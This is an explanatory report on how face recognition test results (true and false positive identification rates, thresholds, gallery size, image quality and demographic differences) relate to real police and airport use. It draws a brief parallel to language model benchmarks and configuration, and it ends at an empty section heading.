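# Worse inputs and operator-chosen thresholds: what AI evaluations say about use in the field

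## What does a test result tell an operator?

An evaluation of an AI system measures how often the system is right on inputs and at settings that the tester chose. The people who later use the system bring other inputs, often worse ones, and can usually change the settings. Face recognition, software that estimates how alike two faces are, shows both differences clearly. Police forces, airlines, border agencies and shops use it to identify people, and testers report its results in a standard vocabulary. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, raise the same problem with many more settings. In both fields, the *vendor* makes and supplies the system, the *tester* measures it, and the *operator* is the organisation, such as a police force or a shop, that runs it and chooses its settings.

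### A single search

Suppose a shop's ceiling camera films a theft from above, and the footage is blurred. A police officer uploads a still from it to a face recognition system. The still is the *probe image*, the photograph of an unknown person. The system holds a *gallery* of known faces, in this case custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. The gallery of the UK's Police National Database has about 16 million searchable images, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025).

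The software finds the face in the still and converts it into a template, a string of numbers computed by a neural network. It compares this template with the template of each gallery photograph and gives each comparison a *similarity score*. The best-scoring photographs, in order, make up the *candidate list*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes two settings that shape this list in its test of the Police National Database's algorithm. One is the maximum number of candidates, and the other is the *threshold*, the score a gallery photograph must reach to appear at all. In the shop case, the operator has typed in both.

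A similarity score is not a probability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the two faces belong to one person. Different products also use different scales. A 2026 briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes thresholds as numbers between 0 and 1, but only some developers use that range. Others use 0 to 100, or 300 to 10,000, according to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, which runs a standing programme of face recognition tests. Patrick Grother of NIST (2026), in *Face Recognition*, gave an example with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One vendor's 2025 algorithm scored the pair at 0.4118, a strong match on its scale. Another vendor's 2014 algorithm scored the same pair at 0.562, which was not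 a match on its scale. A threshold therefore applies to only one algorithm, and often to only one version of it, so an operator that upgrades its software cannot safely keep the old threshold.

The shop search is *one-to-many* because it compares one probe with a whole gallery. A phone that unlocks for its owner does *one-to-one* matching, comparing a live face with the stored one. One-to-many is harder because, if the person is not in the gallery, the algorithm must give every photograph a low score. With 16 million photographs, it has 16 million chances to make a false match.

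### Mated and non-mated searches

What counts as a right answer depends on something the officer does not know, namely whether police have ever photographed the thief in custody. If they have, the search is *mated*, and the right answer is the thief's photograph. If they have not, the search is *non-mated*, and the right answer is an empty list. Testers know which case they are in, because they built the gallery, and so they can count the two separately. The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR) and the *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) are:

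TPIR(N, R, T) = mated searches that return the right person ÷ all mated searches

FPIR(N, T) = non-mated searches that return anyone at all ÷ all non-mated searches

Here N is the number of images in the gallery, R is the maximum length of the candidate list and T is the threshold. A rate reported without these three values is incomplete. NIST more often reports the miss rate, or false negative identification rate, which is 1 − TPIR. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* (Grother, Hom and colleagues, 2021), a study of airport boarding, equates a miss rate of 3% with a TPIR of 97%.

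In a mated search, the wrong person may score highest and push the right one down to second place. For the person wrongly ranked first, this is no different from a false positive in a non-mated search, but the FPIR leaves it out because it covers only non-mated searches. The TPIR counts the search as a miss if the list has room for one name, and as a success if it has room for two. The testing standards had no separate rate for this error when Grother and colleagues wrote.

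### With a threshold and without one

An operator can run the officer's still in two ways. An *investigation* search has no threshold (T = 0), so the system returns a full list of the best-scoring faces, however low their scores, for a person to look through. An *identification* search has a threshold above zero, and the system returns a face only if its score reaches that threshold.

Grother illustrates the two policies with one search and eight candidates, whose scores start at 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626 and fall to 0.016. Under the first policy, a reviewer may look at all eight. Under the second, with the threshold at 3.0, only the top candidate remains. With the same photographs and scores, raising the threshold to 3.2 would leave no candidates, and lowering it to 2.9 would leave two.

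The FPIR is not useful without a threshold, because every non-mated search then returns only wrong people and the rate is always 100%. A test can then report only how often, and how high on the list, the right person appears in mated searches. NIST therefore treats no-threshold results as relevant to investigations in which people judge the candidates, and threshold results as relevant to automated uses such as aircraft boarding, where false positives must be rare. A police force would be misreading a no-threshold score if it took it for the chance that a returned face is the right one, because the score covers only searches for people who were in the database.

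Identification, like investigation, can include a human check. Grother calls the pure form of identification "lights out", meaning that nobody looks at the results. But many operators have people review the candidates that score above a threshold, sometimes simply to limit how many the reviewers have to examine. The UK police's live cameras work this way. They compare passers-by with a *watchlist* of people wanted by the police or the courts, and a high enough score sets off an alert. An officer then compares the two images before deciding what to do, according to the Home Office's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The Police National Database displays up to 50 results, which the police treat as intelligence, not as evidence of identity.

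### Three kinds of test

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC recognise three ways of testing a biometric system. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2007) covers two of them. A *technology* test runs algorithms on previously collected images. A *scenario* test puts volunteers in front of real sensors, usually in a laboratory mock-up of the place where the system will work. ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Biometric performance testing and reporting -- Part 6* (2012) covers the third, the *operational* test, which measures the installed system at its real site on the people who pass through.

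The boarding study by Grother, Hom and colleagues was a technology test. They built 567 imaginary flights of 420 passengers each out of stored photographs from travellers' arrivals in the United States, and then searched those galleries with photographs from departures. A test of this kind can run a huge number of searches, with known identities, and give every vendor's algorithm the same ones. It leaves other questions open, and the study is frank about which:

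- An airline that wants to know which camera to buy needs laboratory trials of the cameras, because the stored images carried no record of the equipment behind them.
- An airline that wants to know what share of passengers the system will send to the gate desk can estimate it from system logs, but only observation at real gates gives a precise answer.
- A security analyst who wants to know whether an impostor in a mask could get through needs people to try it, in a laboratory copy of the system or at the gate itself.

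Grother also watched boarding at several airports in June 2019. Some cameras did not trigger until the passenger had stepped away and come back. Children stood on tiptoe, unprompted, to get their faces in front of a camera more than five feet up. An archive of photographs does not record the times a camera failed to take one, so the miss rate per search can be lower than the miss rate per traveller.

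Operational tests are realistic, but the correct answers are harder to establish. At a real site the tester may not know who the people are, and measuring can disturb what is being measured. The officer investigating the shop theft faces the same difficulty. If the search produces nobody useful, the officer cannot tell whether the thief has never been in custody or the system missed a photograph that was there. Good records of what happened afterwards would help, but the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found that Police Scotland collected no specific data on how well its searches worked.

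### What "99%" covers

In December 2025 the UK government published a *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's test. The *Summary* states that, at the operational setting used by police, the algorithm returned a match in over 99% of searches if the true match was in the gallery. This wording rightly limits the figure to mated searches and makes clear that it depends on a setting. However, the *Summary* does not give the threshold or the length of the candidate list, and it gives no false positive rate alongside the 99%.

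The laboratory's report describes the other conditions. The laboratory set out to assess the algorithm "in an operational setting", but it ran a technology test. The 401 people in the probe images came from acting and extras agencies and from the Police Cadets. They appear in custody-style portraits, phone pictures, ordinary camera shots and selfies. The rules for all four types required a face in focus, without blur and with the eyes open. When a phone picture was blurred, the photographer took another and set the first aside. The gallery held about 180,000 images, roughly one ninetieth of the searchable national collection. The laboratory ran the searches in batches with almost no human involvement and excluded the effect of human review from the study's scope.

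None of this is a fault in the test, which had to hold something fixed to measure anything. The National Physical Laboratory offered its curves as a guide to choosing a threshold "for face images of the type used in the evaluation", and warned that images of different quality might need a different threshold. The still from the shop's ceiling camera is not of that type. Police usually take their probe images from CCTV, phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media, according to the government's summary.

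A score such as "99% accurate" therefore holds for a given kind of input, threshold, gallery, mix of people and human procedure. The mix of people includes the share of searches that are mated, which affects how many of the returned faces are wrong, and the age, sex and ethnicity of the people in the probes and the gallery. NIST cautions that its false positive rates for different groups depend partly on how many members of each group its gallery contains, and so do not carry over to other galleries.

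Grother answers the question of how accurate face recognition is with a list of conditions. In this account, a search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the leading ones, the person is in the database, the photograph there is no more than "X years old" (Grother leaves X open), nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality falls within the "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, blur, resolution and so on within which algorithms work. Twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks are exceptions. The answer applies only to mated searches, where the person is in the database, and not to non-mated searches, where anyone the system names is the wrong person.

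### Who controls which condition

These conditions of use are the *operating conditions* of a test result, and no single party controls them all.

| Condition | Vendor | Tester | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Builds it and releases new versions | Tests one version | Chooses which version to run |
| Probe images | No control | Collects or selects them | Decides which ones to search; controls the camera only at its own sites |
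| Threshold | Defines the score scale and recommends a value | Reports error rates at one or more values | Sets the value in use |
| Gallery | No control | Assembles one for the test | Decides whose photographs go in |
| Mix of people | No control | Fixes it by design | Influences it by choosing where and when to search |
| Human procedure | No control | Usually leaves it out of technology tests | Trains the reviewers and decides what follows a match |

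The threshold is the only condition that all three affect. Grother and colleagues describe the usual sequence: the system's owner decides what false positive rate it can accept, starts from the vendor's recommended threshold, and refines it with offline tests or with logs from the running system. They call the process imprecise, because the false positive rate at any threshold changes with image quality and with who is in the pictures. The operator still makes the final choice. The Home Office writes in its guide that the police, as users, "have to decide what balance they think is right".

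In practice the operator's column may cover more than one body. The Home Office procured the algorithm for the Police National Database, and every force searches with it. A force can decide which stills to submit and how to check the results, but it cannot choose the software. There was more than one version to choose from. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the database ran version 5.5, from 2020, when the vendor had reached 5.9. The table does not cover the blur in the shop's still, because the camera belongs to the shop.

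A language model also has inputs, settings, a vendor and an operator. Its inputs are prompts and documents, such as a hurried question with half the facts missing, a badly scanned contract or a long chain of emails. Its settings are called the *configuration*, which covers everything a deployer can set, including the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message), the sampling settings (how random the choice of each word is), the reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it answers), the tools it may use, the numerical precision at which it runs, and the filters on its inputs and outputs. The vendor is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that builds a product on it. A benchmark score applies to the benchmark's prompts and the configuration the tester used. The closest equivalent to the face recognition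 threshold is a confidence cut-off, below which the product declines to answer or refers the case to a person. An operator can take such a cut-off literally only if the model has good *calibration*, meaning that the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

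## How do input quality and the threshold together produce errors?

A face recognition search produces an error when the right person scores too low or a wrong person scores too high. The quality of the probe image affects the scores, and the threshold determines what counts as too low or too high. An operator who lowers the threshold to make up for poor photographs gets fewer misses and more false positives, often many more.

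### Two distributions and one cut

Suppose a tester runs thousands of mated searches and records the right person's score in each. Most of these scores are high and a few are low, and together they form the *mated distribution*. For non-mated searches, the tester records only the top score, because the candidate list is empty whenever that score falls below the threshold. These top scores form the *non-mated distribution*. It lies higher than the distribution of scores for random pairs of strangers because each search keeps the best of many scores, as Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*.

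A threshold T cuts a piece off each distribution:

miss rate at T = share of mated scores below T

FPIR at T = share of top non-mated scores at or above T

(A short candidate list can also drop the right person, whatever the threshold.) If the two distributions did not overlap, a threshold between them would produce no errors at all. Where they overlap, every threshold produces some. Bhatta and colleagues measure the separation with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in units of their typical spread:

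d′ = |mean mated − mean non-mated| ÷ √((mated variance + non-mated variance) ÷ 2)

With good photographs, one open-source algorithm reached a d′ of 9.98 for Black men and 6.93 for Black women. d′ measures how far apart the scores for same-person and different-person pairs are, and it does not depend on the threshold. It is only a rough guide to errors, because it assumes bell-shaped distributions and the errors come from their tails. The photographs, the algorithm and the gallery determine how much the two distributions overlap, and the threshold only divides the resulting errors between misses and false positives.

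### How worse photographs move the scores

A blurred or tiny face produces a template less similar to that of the same person's clear photograph, so the mated score falls. When Bhatta and colleagues blurred and shrank their probe images but left the gallery sharp, the mated distribution shifted toward lower scores for all three algorithms, while the non-mated distribution hardly moved. At a fixed threshold, misses therefore increase and FPIR stays about the same.

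Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, measured the consequences for a threshold. They set it at 0.495 on good photographs, where the two error rates were equal, and kept it there for worse ones. Then they looked for the threshold that would make the error rates equal again at each level of quality. These are the results for a gallery of 25,852 photographs:

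| Probe image | Threshold | Mated searches that return someone | Non-mated searches that return someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.495 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 0.495 (unchanged) | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 0.373 (re-tuned) | 89.5% | 10.8% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.495 (unchanged) | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 0.322 (re-tuned) | 64.4% | 34.9% |

With the smallest faces, which have about five pixels between the eyes, the original threshold rejects nearly everyone. With the lower, re-tuned threshold, about two thirds of the mated searches return a face, but so do about a third of the non-mated searches. Across the galleries in the experiment, the top face belonged to the right person in only 66% to 84% of the mated searches that passed the re-tuned threshold at this size. An operator could not re-tune the threshold this way, because that requires knowing which searches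 are mated. The experiment used only artificially degraded mugshots of Black men and ten versions of one open-source algorithm.

Miss rates at a fixed threshold also vary widely with real photographs. Ngan (2021), of NIST, reported results for one algorithm at a threshold of 0.757, using a gallery of 1.6 million images and probes from eleven sources within the US Department of Homeland Security. The miss rate ranged from 0.37% for one source to 28.23% for another. The sources probably differ in more than image quality, for instance in who the travellers are, but an operator who moved the algorithm from one source to another and kept the same threshold would be similarly surprised by the change in miss rate.

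Non-mated scores are harder to predict. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) found that they depend on both the quality of the image and whose face it is. *Automatic Face Image Quality Prediction* (2017) noted that poor images may give low scores against strangers too. In its tests, removing the quarter of probe images that people had rated worst slightly raised one commercial algorithm's false match rate, by 0.14%. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, 2025) found in an experiment with synthetic faces that false positives peaked near the original image quality and that misses rose as the images got worse. All of this evidence comes from particular algorithms. NIST writes that poor photographs may increase or reduce the differences in false positives between demographic groups, depending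 on the algorithm, and that nobody has fully characterised the effect.

At a fixed threshold, a poor photograph does not by itself make a false positive likely, and with some algorithms it makes one less likely. The risk is larger when the operator lowers the threshold to reduce misses.

### Why operators lower the threshold

An officer who searches with poor stills and a high threshold gets many empty lists. As in the shop case, the officer cannot tell which are correctly empty and which are misses. Neither kind helps the investigation. Lowering the threshold fills the lists immediately, and some of the new names are right.

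The benefits of a lower threshold are also easier to notice than the drawbacks. People remember an arrest that began with a low-scoring match, but a wrong face that a reviewer dismisses in a minute may leave no record. However, a lower threshold gives reviewers more faces to examine, and that extra work is a reason to raise it. British police raised the threshold on the Police National Database and then lowered it again.

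A person may not be able to correct these errors by looking at the scores. NIST (2019) reported that in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first, but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. A threshold low enough to keep those results will also return the wrong people with similar scores.

### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's October 2025 report gives error rates at five thresholds for the Police National Database's algorithm, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The laboratory ran 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches against about 180,000 gallery images. The same 401 people supplied the probes for both kinds of search. For each non-mated search, the laboratory left the reference photograph of the person in the probe out of the gallery.

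The probes were good images, in focus and with about 200 pixels between the eyes, compared with five or six in the degraded images of Pangelinan and colleagues. Without a threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mated searches and second in two more. It could not process the remaining image. A person intervened on 28 probes with odd results, for example by marking the eye positions by hand.

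With a threshold, the results were:

| Threshold | Right person returned (TPIR) | Right person missed | Non-mated searches that return someone (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

The columns show the two score distributions. Only 8.1% of the mated scores were below 0.90, and 0.2% were below 0.70. About two thirds of the top non-mated scores were below 0.70, and none reached 0.90. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raises TPIR by 7.1 points and FPIR by 2.7 points. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raises TPIR by only 0.8 points, because nearly all the right people are already on the list, but raises FPIR by almost 30 points.

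The 0.0% is based on zero false positives in 3,914 searches. Even if those searches had been independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08% (a common rule of thumb is three divided by the number of searches). Each person supplied about ten searches, so they were not independent, and the true rate could be higher still.

The table also shows that the "over 99%" in the government's *Summary* reveals little about the FPIR. That figure fits thresholds of both 0.75 and 0.70, but the FPIR is 13.1% at 0.75 and 32.6% at 0.70.

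The results in all five rows apply to sharp, well-sized faces. The laboratory warned that other images might need a different threshold, but it did not measure how different.

### One threshold, different error rates for different people

A system normally applies the same threshold to everyone, because it has no means of adjusting itself to the person in the probe. The distributions differ between groups, however, so the error rates do too. The National Physical Laboratory found an FPIR at 0.80 of 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Dividing the groups by sex shows larger gaps:

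| Group | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.70 | TPIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 90.5% |

Age mattered as well. At 0.80 the FPIR was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

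The exact figures are uncertain because the groups were small. The rate for Black women is based on 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be between about 5% and 15%. But the gap between Black women and Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed the false positives for every group but widened the gaps in miss rates between groups. The algorithm missed between 0.4% and 1.4% of each of the six groups at 0.80, but 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men at 0.90. An operator choosing between these settings is therefore choosing whether the groups will be unequal in false positives or in misses.

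The people at risk from a false positive are those in the gallery, whose photographs may turn up in an investigation that has nothing to do with them. Most of the wrong candidates came from the same demographic group as the person in the probe, so the mix of probes affects who turns up. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the probes had matched the demographic mix of recent police arrests instead of being split evenly between groups. At a threshold of 0.70, the share of non-mated searches that returned someone fell from 34% to 13%. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top wrong candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the top wrong candidates. The gallery in this calculation still had equal numbers from each group, unlike a real police gallery.

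### How many of the returned people are right?

TPIR and FPIR are shares of two separate kinds of search. An operator who has a returned face on the screen needs a different number: the chance that it is the right one. That depends on the *base rate*, the share of searches that are mated. If m is that share, then

share of returns that are right = m × TPIR ÷ (m × TPIR + (1 − m) × FPIR)

Take 10,000 searches and the laboratory's error rates. If 500 searches are mated, a threshold of 0.80 finds 99.0% of 500, or 495 right people. It also returns someone in 2.7% of the other 9,500 searches, which makes about 257 false returns. The table repeats the sum for 0.70, and for a force that has photographs of far more of the people it searches for:

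| Mated searches out of 10,000 | Threshold | Right people found | False returns | Share of returns that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.80 | 495 | 257 | 66% |
| 500 | 0.70 | 499 | 3,097 | 14% |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 3,960 | 162 | 96% |
| 4,000 | 0.70 | 3,992 | 1,956 | 67% |

A false return here means a non-mated search that returns one or more people. The sum also leaves out the wrong people who appear beside the right one in mated searches.

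With the same algorithm and the same threshold of 0.80, 96% of returns are correct for one force and 66% for the other. Neither force could get its own figure from the test, because the tester chose the number of mated and non-mated searches. A police force also usually does not know its base rate, the share of its searches that are mated. In some other uses, the base rate is close to 0% or 100%. According to NIST, searches at aircraft boarding are almost always mated, and watchlist searches at a football stadium are almost always non-mated.

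With 500 mated searches, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds four more people and adds about 2,840 false returns, or about 710 for each extra person found. Few operators would accept that. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that poorer photographs lower every mated score by 0.10 and leave the non-mated scores unchanged. A threshold of 0.80 then finds only 460 of the 500, as 0.90 did before, and lowering it to 0.70 finds 495. The total number of false returns at 0.70 is still 3,097, but lowering the threshold now looks much more worthwhile because it finds 35 more people, with about 80 added false returns for each. With good photographs, the operator could have kept the threshold at 0.80 and found the same 495 people with 257 false returns.

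### Larger galleries

Each additional photograph in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to score highly. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites earlier work in which the distribution of non-mated (different-person) scores shifted upward as galleries grew, while the distribution of mated (same-person) scores stayed largely the same. A threshold that worked for a small gallery can therefore let through far more wrong people in a large one.

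The simplest model treats a search as N separate comparisons, each with the same small chance f of a false match. The search is free of false positives only if all N comparisons are, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

If a gallery holds N photographs and the false match rate is f, the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the gallery returns a false positive is roughly N × f, as long as N × f is much smaller than 1. Ten times as many photographs therefore give about ten times as many false positives. NIST gives the example of a casino with 500 known cheats in its gallery and a false match rate of one in a million. About one innocent visitor in 2,000 sets off an alarm, or about five false alarms a day if 10,000 people come in.

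The same formula can project the Cognitec result onto the national collection, which the *Summary* puts at about 19 million images, more than the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's 16 million and about 106 times the size of the test gallery. An FPIR of 2.7% with 180,000 images implies a false match rate of about one in 6.6 million:

f = 1 − (1 − 0.027)^(1/180,000) ≈ 0.00000015

With 19 million images, the FPIR becomes:

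1 − (1 − 0.00000015)^19,000,000 ≈ 94%

Almost every search for a person outside the gallery would return a false match. At a threshold of 0.85, where the test found an FPIR of 0.2%, the same calculation gives a false match in about 19% of these searches.

These figures illustrate how strongly gallery size can matter, but they are not estimates for the Police National Database. The formula assumes that every comparison carries the same independent risk of a false positive, but the laboratory found that false positives cluster on certain faces and groups. Applied separately to the six groups in the table above, the formula gives nearly 100% for Black women, about 35% for Black men, about 10% for White women and zero for White men. The average of the six is about 57%, far below 94%. Differences between individuals within each group would probably lower the average further.

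That calculation also assumes that all six groups grow in proportion, which they would not in practice. If the national gallery followed the arrest figures, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women, roughly six times the 30,000 in the test, and about 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many as in the test. The make-up of a gallery can itself produce differences in accuracy, an effect that *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* (Drozdowski, 2021) compares with theoretical estimates. NIST shows why with a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If two women match falsely 100 times as often as two men do, women have an FPIR of about 20% and men 0.8%, even though women are the minority.

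Repeated photographs of the same person weaken the assumption further. The test's roughly 180,000 images came from about 116,000 people, and the police may photograph the same person at each arrest. If a stranger's first picture did not resemble the probe, a second picture of that stranger adds less risk of a false match than a picture of somebody new.

Finally, the formula does not describe how every algorithm works. NIST reports that some vendors *normalise* scores, adjusting each one using the other scores in the same search, so that a score depends on the whole gallery and not just on two photographs. Others organise the gallery into an index and do not compare the probe with every entry. With some algorithms, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. The National Physical Laboratory used a single gallery size, so its test cannot show whether Cognitec's algorithm behaves this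 way.

An operator can measure whether false positives rise with gallery size on its own system. NIST recommends running large batches of searches offline on the operational system and setting the threshold for the group with the highest false positive identification rate (FPIR). If false positives rise with gallery size, the usual remedy is a higher threshold, but this brings back some of the misses that led the operator to lower it.

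## What have official face recognition tests measured?

The US government has tested face recognition since the early 1990s, mostly on photographs of people standing still and facing a camera. Many of the accuracy figures that vendors and police forces quote come from these tests, which show that the algorithms have improved greatly. Several of the tests also measured how much accuracy falls when the light, head angle or age of the photograph changes, but people quote those results far less often.

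### From FERET to continuous testing

Until 1993, most research groups tested their algorithms on their own small collections of photographs, so nobody could compare the results. The FERET programme, which the US Department of Defense funded from 1993 to 1997, gave them a common collection of 14,126 photographs of 1,199 people. In its last tests, algorithms searched a gallery of about 1,200 frontal portraits for the person shown in another photograph. When that photograph was also a portrait from the same session, the best algorithm ranked the right person first in 96% of searches. The best result fell to 82% when the lighting was different, and to 52% when the two photographs were taken at least 18 months apart. Everyone the algorithms searched for was in the gallery, so the tests did not measure false positives.

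The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) of 2000 evaluated commercial products, whereas earlier tests had evaluated university prototypes. Five vendors took part, and the testers ran separate experiments on compression, distance, lighting, pose, resolution and the time between photographs.

The 2002 test was larger than earlier ones, with 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people from US visa records in Mexico. It also included a smaller set of indoor and outdoor photographs. At a false accept rate of 1%, the best systems in one-to-one matching recognised about 90% of people indoors but only about half outdoors. Larger watchlists also reduced accuracy. With false alarms again at 1%, the best system identified 77% of the people on a watchlist of 25, but 56% on a watchlist of 3,000. NIST found that men were easier to recognise than women, and older people easier than younger ones. It also found that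 video gave only a limited improvement over still photographs.

Phillips, Grother and Micheals, all of NIST, describe the 2002 test protocol in a handbook chapter. The protocol built on FERET's and covered one-to-one matching, *closed-set* identification, in which everyone searched for is in the database, and *open-set* identification, in which some people are not. The FERET and 2002 protocols were the basis for tests in 2006 and 2010.

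The 2006 test used high-resolution portraits and three-dimensional scans. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the best algorithms wrongly rejected about 1% of people, compared with about 20% in 2002. Part of that gain came from better photographs rather than better algorithms. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) tested algorithms from seven companies and three universities on laboratory photographs, visa photographs and police mugshots. In a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm ranked the right person first about 92% of the time.

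NIST ran these tests every two to four years, until companies asked for more frequent results. According to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), developers have been able to submit one-to-one algorithms at any time since 2017, and one-to-many algorithms since February 2018. The programme has been called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) since July 2023.

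### The photographs in the current test

The one-to-many test began with four databases that, by NIST's count, held more than 30.2 million photographs, mostly mugshots, of 14.4 million people. A 2019 update, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, lists the four types as frontal mugshots, profile views, webcam photographs and "wild" images, such as press and amateur pictures. NIST (2020) lists mugshots, profiles and webcam photographs but not wild images, the type closest to what police get from phones and social media. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) added searches with photographs from border crossings and self-service kiosks.

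The table shows the resulting categories and each one's top-ranked developer in February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

| Gallery | Probe | First in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshots of 12 million people | Mugshot | Idemia |
| Mugshots | Mugshot taken 12 or more years later | NEC |
| Mugshots | Webcam photograph | SenseTime |
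| Mugshots | Profile view | CloudWalk |
| Visa photographs | Border photograph | CloudWalk |
| Visa photographs | Kiosk photograph | CloudWalk |
| Border photographs | Border photograph taken 10 or more years later | CloudWalk |

Visa photographs are taken with a dedicated camera and an attendant present. The person faces forward without glasses, and the exposure is good. NIST rates border photographs as medium quality, with some variation in head pose, cropping and exposure. At a kiosk, nobody adjusts the camera, and people may be looking at the screen. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's guide to the one-to-one test, notes that some border and kiosk photographs contain more than one face.

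In one-to-one tests, accuracy varied widely with the types of photographs compared. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports NIST's figures as of April 2023, at false match rates of 0.0001% or 0.001%. Of 503 algorithms, 233 were more than 99% accurate when comparing a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph, but none reached that level when comparing an unposed photograph with one from a kiosk.

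Rankings also change with the photographs. In a March 2026 update of the one-to-one test, which covered more than 350 algorithms, one from the US company ROC had the fourth-lowest miss rate on mugshots. It ranked 14th when one of the faces was turned by 45 degrees or more, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

The airport boarding study gives the clearest figures for one leading algorithm on different photographs. NEC-3 was broadly the most accurate algorithm in NIST's 2018 mugshot test, and in 2021 it was still in the top five there. Grother and colleagues then ran it on border photographs, with an FPIR of 1 in 3,333 for every algorithm and one gallery photograph per traveller. These are some of the miss rates:

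| Algorithm | Submitted | Gallery of 420 (one flight) | Gallery of 42,000 (a security checkpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-010 | February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| Idemia-008 | March 2021 | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| NEC-3 | October 2018 | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| Cognitec-004 | March 2021 | 2.18% | 9.20% |
| Idemia-004 | June 2018 | 8.13% | 17.81% |

When the gallery held one flight, NEC-3 missed ten times as many travellers on these photographs as the best algorithm, partly because it was more than two years older. Idemia's miss rate fell from 8.13% to 0.15% between the two versions in the table, so a vendor's name alone is a poor guide to accuracy. The choice of algorithm affected the miss rate more than a hundredfold increase in gallery size did.

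Algorithms have improved since then on difficult photographs as well. Grother has placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with photographs of 12 million other people and searched for it with later pictures. Around 2023, he could show searches that ranked the portrait first, with a high score, when his head was turned 50 or 60 degrees. By June 2026, he could show one with his head turned 90 degrees. This demonstration on one person gives no error rate, but it shows that old results are a poor guide to what the newest algorithms can do with a turned face.

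### How NIST sets its thresholds

A comparison of miss rates is fair only if the algorithms produce false positives equally often. NIST therefore chooses a false positive identification rate (FPIR) first, then sets each algorithm's threshold so that only that share of non-mated searches (searches for people who aren't in the database) reach it. With 100,000 non-mated searches and a target FPIR of 0.3%, the threshold falls just below the 300th-highest of the searches' top scores. NIST then reports each algorithm's miss rate at its threshold.

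The main one-to-many results use the 0.3% false positive target. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives a miss rate of 0.65% for the company's own algorithm at that setting, on 12 million mugshots in March 2023. The boarding study used a target ten times stricter, 1 in 3,333, because a false positive could let the wrong person onto an aircraft. If none of the passengers were in the database, that rate would produce about one false match in every eight flights of 420 passengers.

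An operator who wants an FPIR of 0.3% cannot simply use NIST's threshold. Vendors submit prototypes from their research laboratories, which may differ from the products they sell, and a different product would need its own threshold. The threshold also depends on the gallery and photographs NIST used. A tester generally needs separate thresholds for visa and webcam photographs to keep the FPIR the same.

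Worse photographs can raise false positives with some algorithms. Grother presented results in which both misses and false matches rose as the head turned further from the camera. He also gave an example of a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against a different person. Bhatta and colleagues saw almost no rise in false matches in their blur experiments, but they used other algorithms and other types of damage. An operator therefore cannot assume that a threshold chosen on good photographs will keep false positives rare on bad ones.

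An operator that repeats NIST's procedure on its own system also has to choose its own target. The 0.3% target is convenient for comparing algorithms, but an operator may need a stricter or looser one.

### Moving people and real cameras

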